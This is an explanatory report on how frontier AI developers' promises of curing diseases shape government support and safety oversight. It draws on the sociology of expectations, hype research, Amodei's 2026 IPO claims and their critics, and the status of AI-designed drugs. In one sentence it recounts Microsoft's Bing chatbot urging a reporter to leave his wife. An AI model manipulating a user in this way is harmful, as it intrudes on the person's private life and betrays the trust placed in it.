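# How promised benefits of frontier AI shape state support and safety oversight

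## What does it mean to say that a promise shapes a technology?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Those companies say their systems will help cure cancer and other major diseases. Governments cannot yet check most of these claims, but they have to decide now how much state support to give, whether as public money, computing, data, land, permits, tax relief, procurement or political protection. They also have to decide on safety oversight, which means the rules, tests, reporting duties and public bodies meant to detect and limit harm from a technology.

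A promissory claim is a public statement that a technology will bring a named benefit, which the speaker uses to gain support before anyone can show the benefit. Such claims are much older than AI, and people have made them about nuclear power, gene therapy and nanotechnology. For about thirty years, social scientists in a field called the sociology of expectations have studied how statements about a technology's future affect what people fund, build and regulate in the present. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, did much of the founding work in the 1990s. Researchers from sociology, economics and innovation studies formed a network in 2002 (Expectations Network, *About the network*), and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is a journal editorial on the field. Most of the early cases came from biotechnology, energy and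 electronics. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) has since applied the approach to AI, and examines why pessimistic stories about it have spread so well.

### Effects before truth

Scholars of expectations put off the question of whether a promised cure will arrive, partly because nobody can answer it when it matters. A minister who must approve a grant this year will see the trial results long after the laboratory has spent the money.

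They also put it off because the answer may depend on how people respond. A statement is performative when it helps to bring about, or to prevent, the situation it describes. In the textbook example, a rumour that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. Technological promises work more slowly. In Nerlich's (2017) account, portraying the future in a certain way prompts actions in the present, such as investments, that bring that future closer. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the change of method as a move from looking into the future to looking at how people use it today to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty.

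To say that a promise "shapes" a technology is therefore shorthand for saying that some people who hear the promise change what they fund, study or permit. This influence has a limit that is important in medicine, where belief in a promise can lead people to fund a clinical trial and enrol in it but cannot make the drug work. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, notes that genes, cells and viruses often do not behave as researchers planned. The theory should therefore be strongest at explaining budgets, programmes and rules, and weakest at explaining whether a cure arrives.

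A promise moves people more when it answers a problem that everyone already recognises as urgent, and when the speaker's record makes the answer credible. Almost no problem is more widely recognised as urgent than disease. Brown and Michael cite Michael Mulkay's study of parliamentary debates on embryology, in which appeals to hope proved very hard to argue against. When a promise succeeds fully, people stop treating the technology as one option among several. Joly and Le Renard (2021) write in *The past futures of TS promises* that it then appears "as a necessity".

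### The promise-requirement cycle

Van Lente, partly in work with his colleague Arie Rip, described how such talk turns into organised activity. In the promise-requirement cycle, an accepted promise becomes a duty to deliver, and so justifies money, protected space and further promises. One of their cases was membrane technology. A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Engineers use membranes for jobs as different as taking salt out of sea water, cleaning the blood of kidney patients and separating gases. In van Lente and Rip's account, the promise of a single membrane technology came before the field, and a social world of researchers, firms and funders grew up around that promise.

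The cycle begins when someone states the promise, usually in loose terms. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe diffuse pictures of possible worlds. For membranes, the picture was cheap, clean separation across many industries. Vagueness is useful at this stage because people with different interests can all find a place in the picture. Borup and Konrad observe the same thing in nanotechnology, a label that grouped existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry and irritated some of the scientists it covered.

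Once the promise is circulating, others have to take a position on it, and even silence is treated as a position. A chemical company may doubt that membranes will replace its distillation columns, but it must still consider what happens if a competitor believes they will. A research ministry that rejects the idea now has to explain why.

Supporters then turn the general promise into an agenda of specific requirements. A membrane, for example, must pass enough liquid, survive the chemicals and not clog. These requirements give laboratories something to work on and funders something to pay for. The money that follows brings what van Lente calls a protected space, in which a project can continue for a while without beating the established method on cost or performance.

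The money comes with an obligation. A clogged membrane, which would have been an ordinary research result before the grant, becomes a failure to deliver that someone must account for. Brown describes the outcome as a network of mutually binding obligations among innovators, investors, consumers and regulators. At the next review the participants strengthen the promise, qualify it or drop it, and the round starts again. Borup and Konrad say repeated rounds may narrow the gap between the promise and the actual technology, but do not always. They contrast this with an ordinary purchase, where the buyer can soon compare the product with the seller's description.

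The cycle can also break. Brown reports Van Lente's finding that advocates talk more confidently as problems mount, because their backers need more reassurance. Eventually the effort becomes too great, support collapses abruptly and people look for someone to blame. Brown sees this pattern in British research on transplanting animal organs into people. The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the leading firm, Imutran, almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

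The theory does not by itself predict that promises weaken safety oversight. Protected space may include relief from rules as well as from competition, which could weaken oversight. But a duty to deliver gives the funder leverage over the recipient, and the funder can include safety conditions in the requirements. Brown adds that large claims about what a technology can do also feed fears of what it might do, so they can increase demand for regulation. Evidence about particular cases is needed to determine which of these effects is strongest.

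### How people remember failed promises

Promises fail often enough that one might expect audiences to learn from the failures. Brown and Michael in effect tested this by asking people to look back on xenotransplantation, the use of animal tissues and organs in human transplant surgery. They collected documents going back two decades or more, interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy officials in depth, and held discussion groups with members of the public.

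In the early 1990s, new methods of genetic modification made it seem possible to disguise pig organs from the human immune system. One British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. These hopes had faded by the time of the interviews, and the interviewees gave much the same explanation. A government regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed to be "just round the corner", once researchers got past hyperacute rejection, the immediate immune attack on a foreign organ. But there turned out to be other immune barriers after that one.

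The interviewees disagreed when Brown and Michael asked whether embryonic stem cells, then the newest hope in medicine, would follow the same course. A kidney surgeon with experience of xenotransplant research thought they would not, because putting a pig kidney into a human went against basic biology, whereas stem cells faced no comparable obstacle and would probably progress quite quickly. A biotechnology researcher with a leading role at the Roslin Institute, the centre of early cloning work, expected stem cells to run into the "same brick walls" and attributed the optimism to people looking for money.

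People who agree about a past disappointment can draw opposite lessons from it. Brown and Michael call the act of recalling an earlier future "retrospecting prospects", and the use of that memory in an argument about a new future "prospecting retrospects". A failed promise does not automatically damage the next, because its supporters can say that the earlier technology was different in kind. A sceptic who says that history is repeating itself discourages investment. Neither the supporter nor the sceptic is describing the past neutrally. The evidence for this is thin, since Brown and Michael call the interviews they quote a small snapshot, and it shows how people make such arguments better than it shows how common each argument is.

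### The certainty trough

Brown and Michael explain the disagreement between the surgeon and the biotechnologist with an idea from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. MacKenzie related people's doubts about a piece of technical knowledge to their distance from where it is produced. The people who produce it have many doubts, because they know how many judgements and accidents lie behind a clean result. Users and sponsors, a step further away, see mainly the result and are more certain. Opponents and outsiders are also doubtful, often on moral, economic or political grounds. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because uncertainty, drawn as a curve, dips in the middle.

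The model fits the interviews fairly well. The biotechnologist worked close to the research and generalised from one disappointment to the next. The surgeon knew xenotransplantation first-hand but was in roughly the position of a future user of stem cells. Expertise in one technology evidently does not carry over to its successor, so an expert may hear the promises made for the newer technology as a layperson would.

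Brown and Michael make two changes to the model. First, they let it change over time, because confidence in xenotransplantation shrank as the problems became visible, leaving fewer people in the trough. Second, they address the fact that scientists make some of the boldest promises, which seems to conflict with the model. They argue that such scientists occupy two roles. These scientists are cautious as researchers, but speak with a user's certainty when they act as entrepreneurs and use their own findings to attract investment.

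Brown shows the change of role by comparing journal articles with press releases about the same work. The articles include qualifications and alternative explanations, while the releases describe breakthroughs and firsts, which makes it hard to blame journalists alone for hype. Sometimes the promises and the caveats appear in the same document. A January 2000 press release from PE Corporation, the parent of the gene-sequencing company Celera Genomics, ended with a legal notice listing reasons its expectations might not come true, including the uncertain value of some of the company's data.

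The implication for public policy is that officials who fund a technology tend to be among the people most certain about it, and also among those who bear the losses if it fails. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can gain immediately from a rising share price, while the burden of later failure usually falls on investors, patients and public authorities. In Iceland, Brown recounts, the government pressed for citizens to have access to shares in deCODE, the company that was commercialising the national genetic register. Many citizens invested large sums, and after the company's listing the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

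### The hype cycle and its critics

The best-known picture of how expectations change is the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, drew in 1995. In it, expectations of a new technology rise steeply to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb part of the way back to a plateau of productive use. (This trough is a dip in enthusiasm over time and is unrelated to MacKenzie's.) Fenn at first meant the chart as a warning to companies not to buy too early.

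The evidence does not support treating the cycle of hype and disappointment as a law of nature, though many people now do. Borup and Konrad report such cycles only "in some areas", with information technology and biotechnology as their examples, and add that expectations may collapse several times within one field. The programme of a 2003 Expectations Network workshop listed the generality of such cycles as an open question. A decade later, van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and found that the shape of the hype varied considerably. Brown, however, considered it almost inevitable that inflated early expectations would end in some disillusionment.

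Brown and Michael raise a more basic objection, which is that the reasoning is circular. People treat high hopes as the sign that a technology is at an early stage, then explain the high hopes by the early stage. An observer who places AI "at the peak" generally has no measure of its position apart from the hopes, so cannot use that position to predict that the hopes will fall. The chart also fits only the technologies that survive, since a technology that disappears never reaches the plateau.

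It also matters which expectation is said to be falling. Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard distinguish expectations about a particular product, which change quickly, from expectations about a whole field, which last longer, and from broad ideas about the technology's purpose in society, which last longest. For example, a promised drug can miss its date without weakening the belief that its field will transform medicine.

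The most durable of these ideas have their own literature. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term sociotechnical imaginary for a shared vision of a desirable future that a society believes science and technology can bring about, and that it performs in public and builds into its institutions. They first compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American institutions presented the state chiefly as responsible for containing a dangerous force, while South Korean institutions presented nuclear power as a means of national development. An imaginary is broader than a promissory claim and harder to refute, because it contains a view of what the state is for as well as a forecast. The concept helps to explain why a claim that persuades one government does not persuade another. It is less useful for explaining timing, since an idea that has been part of a country's politics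 for decades cannot easily account for a decision taken in a particular month.

Professionals have begun to manage short-term hype. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter from a recent book on the digital economy, describes how industry analysts now rank young companies, sort them into categories and question their claims in private briefings. Other specialists coach the companies to frame their promises so that analysts will recognise and endorse them, and customers use the analysts' charts and rankings to time their purchases. In this account hype is partly "tamed", though unmanaged hype continues alongside it. The research covers only digital business, and according to the chapter, the size of the effect on decisions has yet to be shown. If something similar happens in politics, the wording of a promise will be a poor guide to what its author believes, because advisers will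 have fitted it to the audience.

### Telling a cause from a coincidence

The main weakness of this approach is that a typical study does not show that a promise caused a decision. It shows only that people made the promise, that a favourable decision came later and that the decision-makers repeated the promise. A government may support AI because it fears falling behind China, because companies lobbied well or because its armed forces want the technology, and then mention cancer because the prospect of better treatment is popular. The order of events can even mislead, because scientists who know that a ministry is about to spend money will shape their promises to suit it. The theory also risks explaining too much, since researchers can say that the promise mobilised support if the technology succeeds and that the hype collapsed if it fails. Some independent check is needed because the theory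 fits either outcome.

Evidence that a promise shaped a technology may appear in the legal text, where a statute, funding call or permit can give the promised benefit as its justification. A mention in the preamble is weak evidence, because preambles tend to list every respectable reason available. The evidence is much stronger if the benefit determines what the law does, for instance if an exemption applies only to medical uses, or if a grant ends when a health milestone is missed.

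Decision-makers' testimony can reveal motives that a text leaves out. One regulator whom Brown and Michael interviewed explained that the British committee on xenotransplantation included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons, because everyone expected transplants of whole organs rather than, say, of animal cells into the brain. This is unusually good evidence because it connects a specific expectation to a specific feature of an oversight body. Most testimony is vaguer, and hindsight affects it. The kidney surgeon admitted to "being wise after the event", and people commonly revise their earlier expectations to fit what happened, so minutes and letters from the time are better evidence than interviews ten years later.

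Comparing cases can help separate the effect of a promise from the effects of foreign rivalry and lobbying. The ideal comparison would be between two governments that face the same foreign rival and the same lobby, where only one has heard and accepted the promise. No such pair exists, but rougher comparisons are still useful. If support continues unchanged after a promised benefit fails to appear, the promise was probably not sustaining it, unless the programme had by then created jobs and gained defenders of its own. Spending priorities are also evidence. A government motivated mainly by the hope of cures should fund clinical trials and health data, while one motivated mainly by military rivalry should put chips and defence first. These motives overlap, however, because "we must get there before China" is partly a claim about how valuable the technology will be.

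Experiments test causation most directly. A researcher randomly assigns people to read about a technology with or without a promised cure, then asks what funding or regulation they favour. Because chance alone decides who reads which version, a reliable difference in the answers must come from the promise. But the setting is far from real politics. The subjects are usually members of the public, and they read one short text with no opposing argument and don't vote on anything. An experiment can therefore show that a promised cure can change opinion, but finding out whether it changed a particular legislature's decision still requires the drafts, the minutes and accounts from the people who were there.

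## What do frontier AI developers promise, and what part do their warnings play?

The best-known promises that AI will end major diseases come from the heads of the companies building it, mainly Sam Altman of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Dario Amodei of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their promises differ in how firmly they name a disease, a date and a condition, and these details determine whether anyone can later hold them to their claims.

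### The promises, 2024 to 2026

In *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay for general readers published on his personal website on 23 September 2024, Altman predicted that within a couple of decades people would do things their grandparents would have taken for magic. He promised prosperity for everyone, on the equally general condition that society find a way through the risks. In a February 2025 post quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), he was still writing about science as a whole, saying that AI would probably make scientific progress much faster and that this might matter more than anything else it did.

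Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he put on his own website in October 2024, is far more specific than Altman's essay and about ten times as long. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a close comparison of the two texts, lists Amodei's medical predictions: cures for most infectious disease and most mental illness, elimination of most cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a doubling of the human lifespan. Amodei guessed that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Those years would begin only once "powerful AI" existed, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or much later. He also gave five reasons why intelligence alone might not be enough: the slowness of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of some problems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics.

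In a June 2025 interview that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes, Hassabis said artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cure "terrible diseases" and lengthen healthy lives, and that it would begin to arrive in 2030. AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Shrivastav writes in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that Hassabis has also spoken of a possible "end of disease" within the next decade.

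Dario Amodei once rejected a proposal that Anthropic run a charm offensive about benefits such as drug discovery. According to *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati), a director suggested it at a meeting with investors and advisers before the company sold shares to the public, and Amodei replied that this was what people had done in the past. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he called failure to deliver the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own.

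The firmest promise came three months later, when Anthropic began marketing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on 10 November 2026. It released a video for investors that lasts around 42 minutes, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*. In the video, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes his next remark, that "if we do this right" humanity can create an "age of miracles".

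If we count from the date of the video, the deadline falls before November 2036. That is compatible with the 2024 essay's forecast if powerful AI arrives in 2026. But the essay's timetable depends on when powerful AI arrives, and the quoted sentence drops that condition. The sentence also refers to cancer, where the essay refers to "most cancer".

The letter to investors from Anthropic's seven co-founders, which the company first published with its original IPO filing, is more careful. The founders write that AI will greatly accelerate biology and medicine, but only that it will "potentially" cure diseases and could bring cures "within reach". They add rare genetic disorders and the major infectious diseases to the list and leave out mental illness. The passages that Constantin quotes contain no deadline. An investor would find it much harder to prove the letter wrong than the video.

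Singh reports in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* that before the opening bell on 19 November, the first day of trading, Amodei told the audience about a treatment that had come too late for his father. He said he believed AI could help scientists develop the next one sooner. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* cites experts who think drug discovery could also become a lucrative business for the company.

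### How such a promise is built

The video claim starts with diseases that nearly everyone fears, for themselves or for a relative, which gives the audience a reason to care about a technology they may otherwise find abstract or unwelcome. Less than ten years is soon enough for many people who are now ill to hope for a cure, and for a government to feel it should prepare. However, most of the investors and ministers who act on the claim will have sold their shares or left office before anyone can check it.

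Amodei attached the condition "if we do this right" to the age of miracles, but qualified his sentence about the four diseases only with "I think". A listener who runs the two sentences together will hear the promise of cures as conditional too. If the cures do not come, Amodei can then say that someone did not do it right, and because he said "we", that could mean Anthropic, the industry or the government.

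Amodei then connected the promise to safety, telling investors that the company that gets the risks right will have "the license to operate that ...". Safety is part of what Anthropic is selling here, because a trusted company will be allowed to continue and so collect the medical and commercial rewards. This gives shareholders a reason to tolerate spending on safety. It also gives the company a reason to *appear* safe, which outsiders can judge more easily than whether it is safe. Amodei often pairs promises with warnings. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports him forecasting faster drug design while warning of misuse, economic disruption and loss of human control.

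Barkett finds a similar construction in Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays and describes four moves they share. First, both writers distance themselves from hype before making very large claims. Amodei observed that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise their own benefits, and said he disliked leaders who talk like prophets. Second, both place AI at the end of a long story of human progress, so that its arrival seems to be nobody's decision. Altman reduced decades of disputed research and investment to the words "deep learning worked". Third, both mention dangers and then return to the optimistic forecast. Fourth, both make their own companies seem necessary while hardly mentioning them. Anthropic's name appears only twice in Amodei's essay, and neither man discusses competitors or revenue.

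Because the two men run rival companies and write very differently, Barkett concludes that the pattern their essays share comes from their position as well as from personality or marketing. That is plausible, but two essays are limited evidence, and Barkett accepts that imitation or common market pressures may explain part of the likeness. Barkett is also a little hard on Amodei in arguing that his admissions of difficulty do nothing to narrow his claims, since Amodei settled on a tenfold acceleration and treated a hundredfold one as only a possibility. Barkett studied the texts and not their readers, so the analysis cannot show that the essays persuaded anyone.

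### Replies to the November claim

The reaction to the video was quick and mostly hostile. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Constantin adds that *Business Insider* had gathered objections from doctors and a biotechnology executive by the following day. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that cancer is more than one disease and will take more than a decade to eradicate, and he called curing mental illness that quickly "absolute fantasy". According to the headline of his article, *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026), the head of one of the world's largest drug companies also objected.

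Marcus and several of the people he quotes compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, who was convicted of fraud over her blood-testing company, Theranos. The comparison is weak in one important respect, because Holmes misrepresented what a device could already do, while Amodei made a forecast, which can be reckless without being fraudulent.

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, has called such projections "complete BS", according to Shrivastav, who does not say when Leiden made the remark. The industry usually objects to the timeline. Developing a drug takes 10 to 12 years, most of it spent on testing and approval, so a compound discovered on the day of the video would normally reach patients after Amodei's deadline.

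These critics mainly dispute the timing, and few deny that AI will help medical research. Their doubts fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, since Lauterbach and the drug executives know how often promising treatments fail, while the heads of AI companies see medicine largely from outside. But drug companies are not neutral judges, since they are potential customers and competitors of the AI developers.

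Anthropic bases its case largely on work already under way. In their letter, written before the criticism, the founders say the company helps drug makers with tasks from discovery to clinical trials, and that its tools cut the time needed to write trial reports "from months to minutes". Constantin notes that they also cite work with the World Health Organization. Faster paperwork is a benefit, but it is far from a cure, and it does not answer the objection about how long the trials themselves take.

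### Whether newspapers amplify the promises

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether journalists repeat and exaggerate such promises, as many critics assume. The study covered all 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022 in which AI was a central topic. Three trained graduate students coded each article for benefits, costs, sources and tone. They recorded hype where an article contained grandiose expectations, and disappointment where it described AI as falling short of earlier expectations.

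Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, but disappointment was clearly more common. Hype usually took up a sentence or two and was linked to someone from the company whose product was being discussed. Nine articles in ten were about the present. Medical benefits came up in 16 per cent of them, and only a few mentioned an existential threat to humanity. The coverage was still mildly favourable, with benefits outweighing costs in 46 per cent of articles and the reverse in 37 per cent.

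Articles differed much more by whom they quoted. Benefits dominated in 71 per cent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, but in 12 per cent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Part of this gap must come from the subject matter, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the maker. Articles that quoted politicians or officials were mostly about drawbacks. So, at least in these newspapers that year, politicians were not mainly repeating the industry's promises.

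That year ended five months before ChatGPT's release, during a lull in AI coverage, which had peaked in 2019 and did not surge again until 2023. Vicsek and colleagues therefore show that serious newspapers do not always hype AI, but their study does not cover the period after frontier AI became famous.

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles, all from November 2022 to August 2024. He attributes the excitement about chatbots to both companies and the press. Companies presented chatbots as if they knew everything, with OpenAI inviting users to "ask me anything". Journalists dwelt on chatbots' eerie behaviour, most famously when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife. The newspaper also described a battle between technology giants more eagerly than the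 executives themselves did. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, told one of its interviewers that talk of a "race" sometimes worried him.

The two studies are compatible because they cover different periods and answer different questions. Bareis selected articles about chatbots' abilities and interpreted the language of those articles, so he can explain how hype worked where it occurred but not what share of coverage was hype.

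Belsunces Gonçalves argues that enthusiasm for AGI has outlasted ordinary hype because it rests on "deep hype", a promise of civilisational change too distant and vague for anyone to check in the present. Experts disagree about what AGI is, what it will do, when it will come and how it will make money, and he says each uncertainty lets supporters revise the promise without abandoning it. His paper is theoretical and relies on selected quotations, and it does not measure whether vagueness prolongs investment.

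Amodei's roadshow claim only partly fits the concept. It names four diseases and sets a deadline, so it is far easier to check than a promise to elevate humanity. But "relics of the past" is still vague. It could describe a disease that nobody catches any more, like smallpox, or a cancer that people still get but doctors routinely cure.

### Do warnings also advertise the technology?

Developers who promise cures also issue some of the gravest warnings about AI. In February 2023, Altman called the transition to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. Three months later, he told a US Senate subcommittee about the possible existential risks of rogue AI and asked Congress to create a licensing agency.

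Some scholars think such warnings promote AI as effectively as the promises do. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's inflated claims and turns them into fears. The effect is much older than AI. Audétat recalls that in 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted a science that would soon modify people and eradicate common diseases. Aldous Huxley made the prediction famous by mocking it in his novel *Brave New World*.

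Audétat argues that by about 2010 the promises of science, including cures for cancer, had become too optimistic to be believed, and that darker stories then attracted more attention. His main example is a 2013 study by two Oxford economists, who estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation. The estimate was reported around the world, while a more balanced survey of experts the following year was barely noticed. He adds that the excitement helped to attract investment and pushed governments to produce AI strategies. His argument rests on examples rather than measurements, and stories about human extinction may not spread in the same way, or for the same reasons, as stories about job losses.

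Bareis extends the argument to warnings of extinction. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May a second statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the second statement's wording to the European Parliament that September. According to Bareis, the letters brought chatbots maximum attention and crowded out questions about disinformation and about who owns the models and data, yet no company paused its work. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026), Vertesi, boyd and colleagues describe talk of existential risk as a "safety decoy" that makes the companies look best placed to prevent the danger and distracts critics from the wealth and power those companies are accumulating.

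The history of the warnings is evidence against the idea that companies invented them as publicity. Vertesi and colleagues themselves trace the extinction argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom around the turn of the millennium, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some people who now repeat it have no AI model to sell. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a university computer scientist, signed both letters and raised his concerns with the US Senate twice in 2023.

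Others have left jobs over their concerns, though these cases are not clear evidence of sincerity. Vertesi and colleagues note that most of Anthropic's leaders left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting existential risk. Leaving was a sacrifice at the time, but they also created a rival company that now presents safety as one of its strengths. Timnit Gebru, who helped to lead Google's ethical AI team, lost her post in a dispute over how the company used the technology. Her case shows that people can lose their jobs for giving warnings, but she is a prominent critic of the extinction argument, so it is weak evidence about whether those who make that argument are sincere.

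Much of the dispute comes from confusing a speaker's motive with a warning's effect. A sincere warning can still promote the thing it describes. Audétat recounts how, in 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic war. The book encouraged Szilard to continue his research and to warn that others had to build the bomb before the Nazis did. Few would say Szilard was advertising nuclear weapons, but his warning gave a reason to build them.

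### What evidence would tell a warning from an advertisement

The best evidence of speakers' motives is how they act when heeding a warning would hurt their own interests. The California bill SB 1047, for example, would have required safety testing from developers of the most advanced models and made them liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis reports that the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, helped draft the bill, and that big technology companies lobbied against it before the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The Center evidently wanted its warning to have legal consequences. But "big technology companies" is too broad a category to show any one speaker's motives, and a fair test would compare each company's public warnings with its own lobbying on the same bill.

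Private records would also help show whether the warnings are sincere. They probably are if executives sound as worried in internal messages as they do in public, and probably are not if executives discuss fear as a way to raise money. The meeting at which Amodei turned down a charm offensive provides a little evidence of this kind, but it is ambiguous. It suggests that he did not want to use medical hopes for publicity at that time. On Audétat's theory, however, a leader who understood publicity would also avoid cheerful promises, because audiences had stopped believing them.

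Measuring the effect of warnings requires different data. If warnings work as advertising, investment in AI companies should rise more after a prominent warning than in similar periods without one. Bareis acknowledges that his study contains no financial figures. Researchers could also give randomly chosen readers a warning about extinction and ask how capable they think AI is, whether they would invest in it and whether they want stricter rules. If all three increased, each side of the dispute would be partly right.

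The claim that talk of catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms is the easiest to test, because Vicsek and colleagues have already measured earlier newspaper coverage. In 2021 and 2022, about a quarter of the articles they studied raised concerns about power, regulation and oversight, a quarter discussed bias or inequality, and a fifth dealt with privacy and surveillance. Researchers could code later articles from the same newspapers in the same way. A fall in those shares as talk of extinction grew would support Bareis, while steady or rising shares would suggest that the warnings had also drawn attention to AI's other problems.

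## Which promises about AI have been kept so far?

Developers make capability promises about what a model will be able to do, such as prove a theorem or design a molecule, and benefit promises about what will happen to people as a result, such as patients surviving cancer. They can keep a capability promise largely by their own efforts, but a benefit promise also depends on patients, hospitals, drug companies and regulators, and on how the disease behaves.

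Developers have often delivered promised capabilities ahead of schedule. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof as soon as a model has written it, but in biology, companies report most of the results themselves. The two-year-old start-up Chai Discovery, which investors valued at $3.8 billion in July 2026, had by then reported that 16 per cent of the antibodies its model designed from scratch were hits. The company called this 100 times better than earlier computational methods, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review of the field by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

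Promises about capability and promises about benefits are easy to confuse, because a developer that correctly predicted its models would prove theorems sounds more credible when it promises progress against cancer. But a good record on capability is evidence about benefits only if the limits of the model's abilities were holding those benefits back. In medicine, much of the delay comes after the model has finished its work.

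### From a computer's idea to a treatment

The best-documented AI-designed drug is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Its developer is Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong.

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body whose activity seems to drive the disease. Insilico's software proposed a protein called TNIK, which nobody had previously linked to fibrosis, according to a lead investigator on the drug's trials. Insilico also used generative AI for the next step, finding a compound that acts on the target and behaves well in the body. Researchers then test the compound in cells and animals.

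AI has shortened these early steps. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, written by the company's scientists, reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a preclinical candidate, the compound a company picks for final safety tests before human trials. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as the industry norm, which is one and a half to three and a half years longer. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, puts the company's record times at 9 to 18 months. After that, "you're moving with the speed of traffic", he said in a briefing described in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

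He used "traffic" to mean human trials, which have three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) summarises guidance on them from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase I tests the drug in 20 to 100 people for several months to find a safe dose, and about 70 per cent of drugs move on to Phase II. Phase II looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients over up to two years, and about a third of drugs move on. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and 25 to 30 per cent move on. The company then applies for approval.

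Human trials have not become shorter overall. The time from the first human trial to approval fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025, according to data from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, reported in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruiting patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) adds that the gaps between trials grew by three months. Drug companies already use AI to find patients, set up trials and handle data, and Anthropic's founders cite faster report-writing. Delays elsewhere outweighed any time these tools saved in 2025.

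Approval does not guarantee that patients will get the drug either. Bristol Myers Squibb launched the psoriasis pill Sotyktu in 2022 and expected it to be a blockbuster, but its worldwide sales were only $291 million in 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

### AI-designed drugs at the end of 2026

The FDA has not yet approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027. In a head-to-head trial, 36.5 per cent of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 per cent of those taking Sotyktu (Campbell, 2026, *EADV 2026*).

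It is less clear whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Bristol Myers Squibb was already pursuing the same target with Sotyktu. Nimbus's head of research says he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug". If the FDA approves zasocitinib, some people will still call it the first AI drug, but the approval will be weak evidence that AI can find new ways to treat disease.

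At least two other candidates are in Phase III. Generate Biomedicines is testing GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, in two trials of 786 people each. The company says it optimised the antibody with AI. The first patient in rentosertib's Phase III trial took the drug in September 2026. None of these three leading drugs treats cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease or mental illness, the four conditions that Amodei told investors would disappear.

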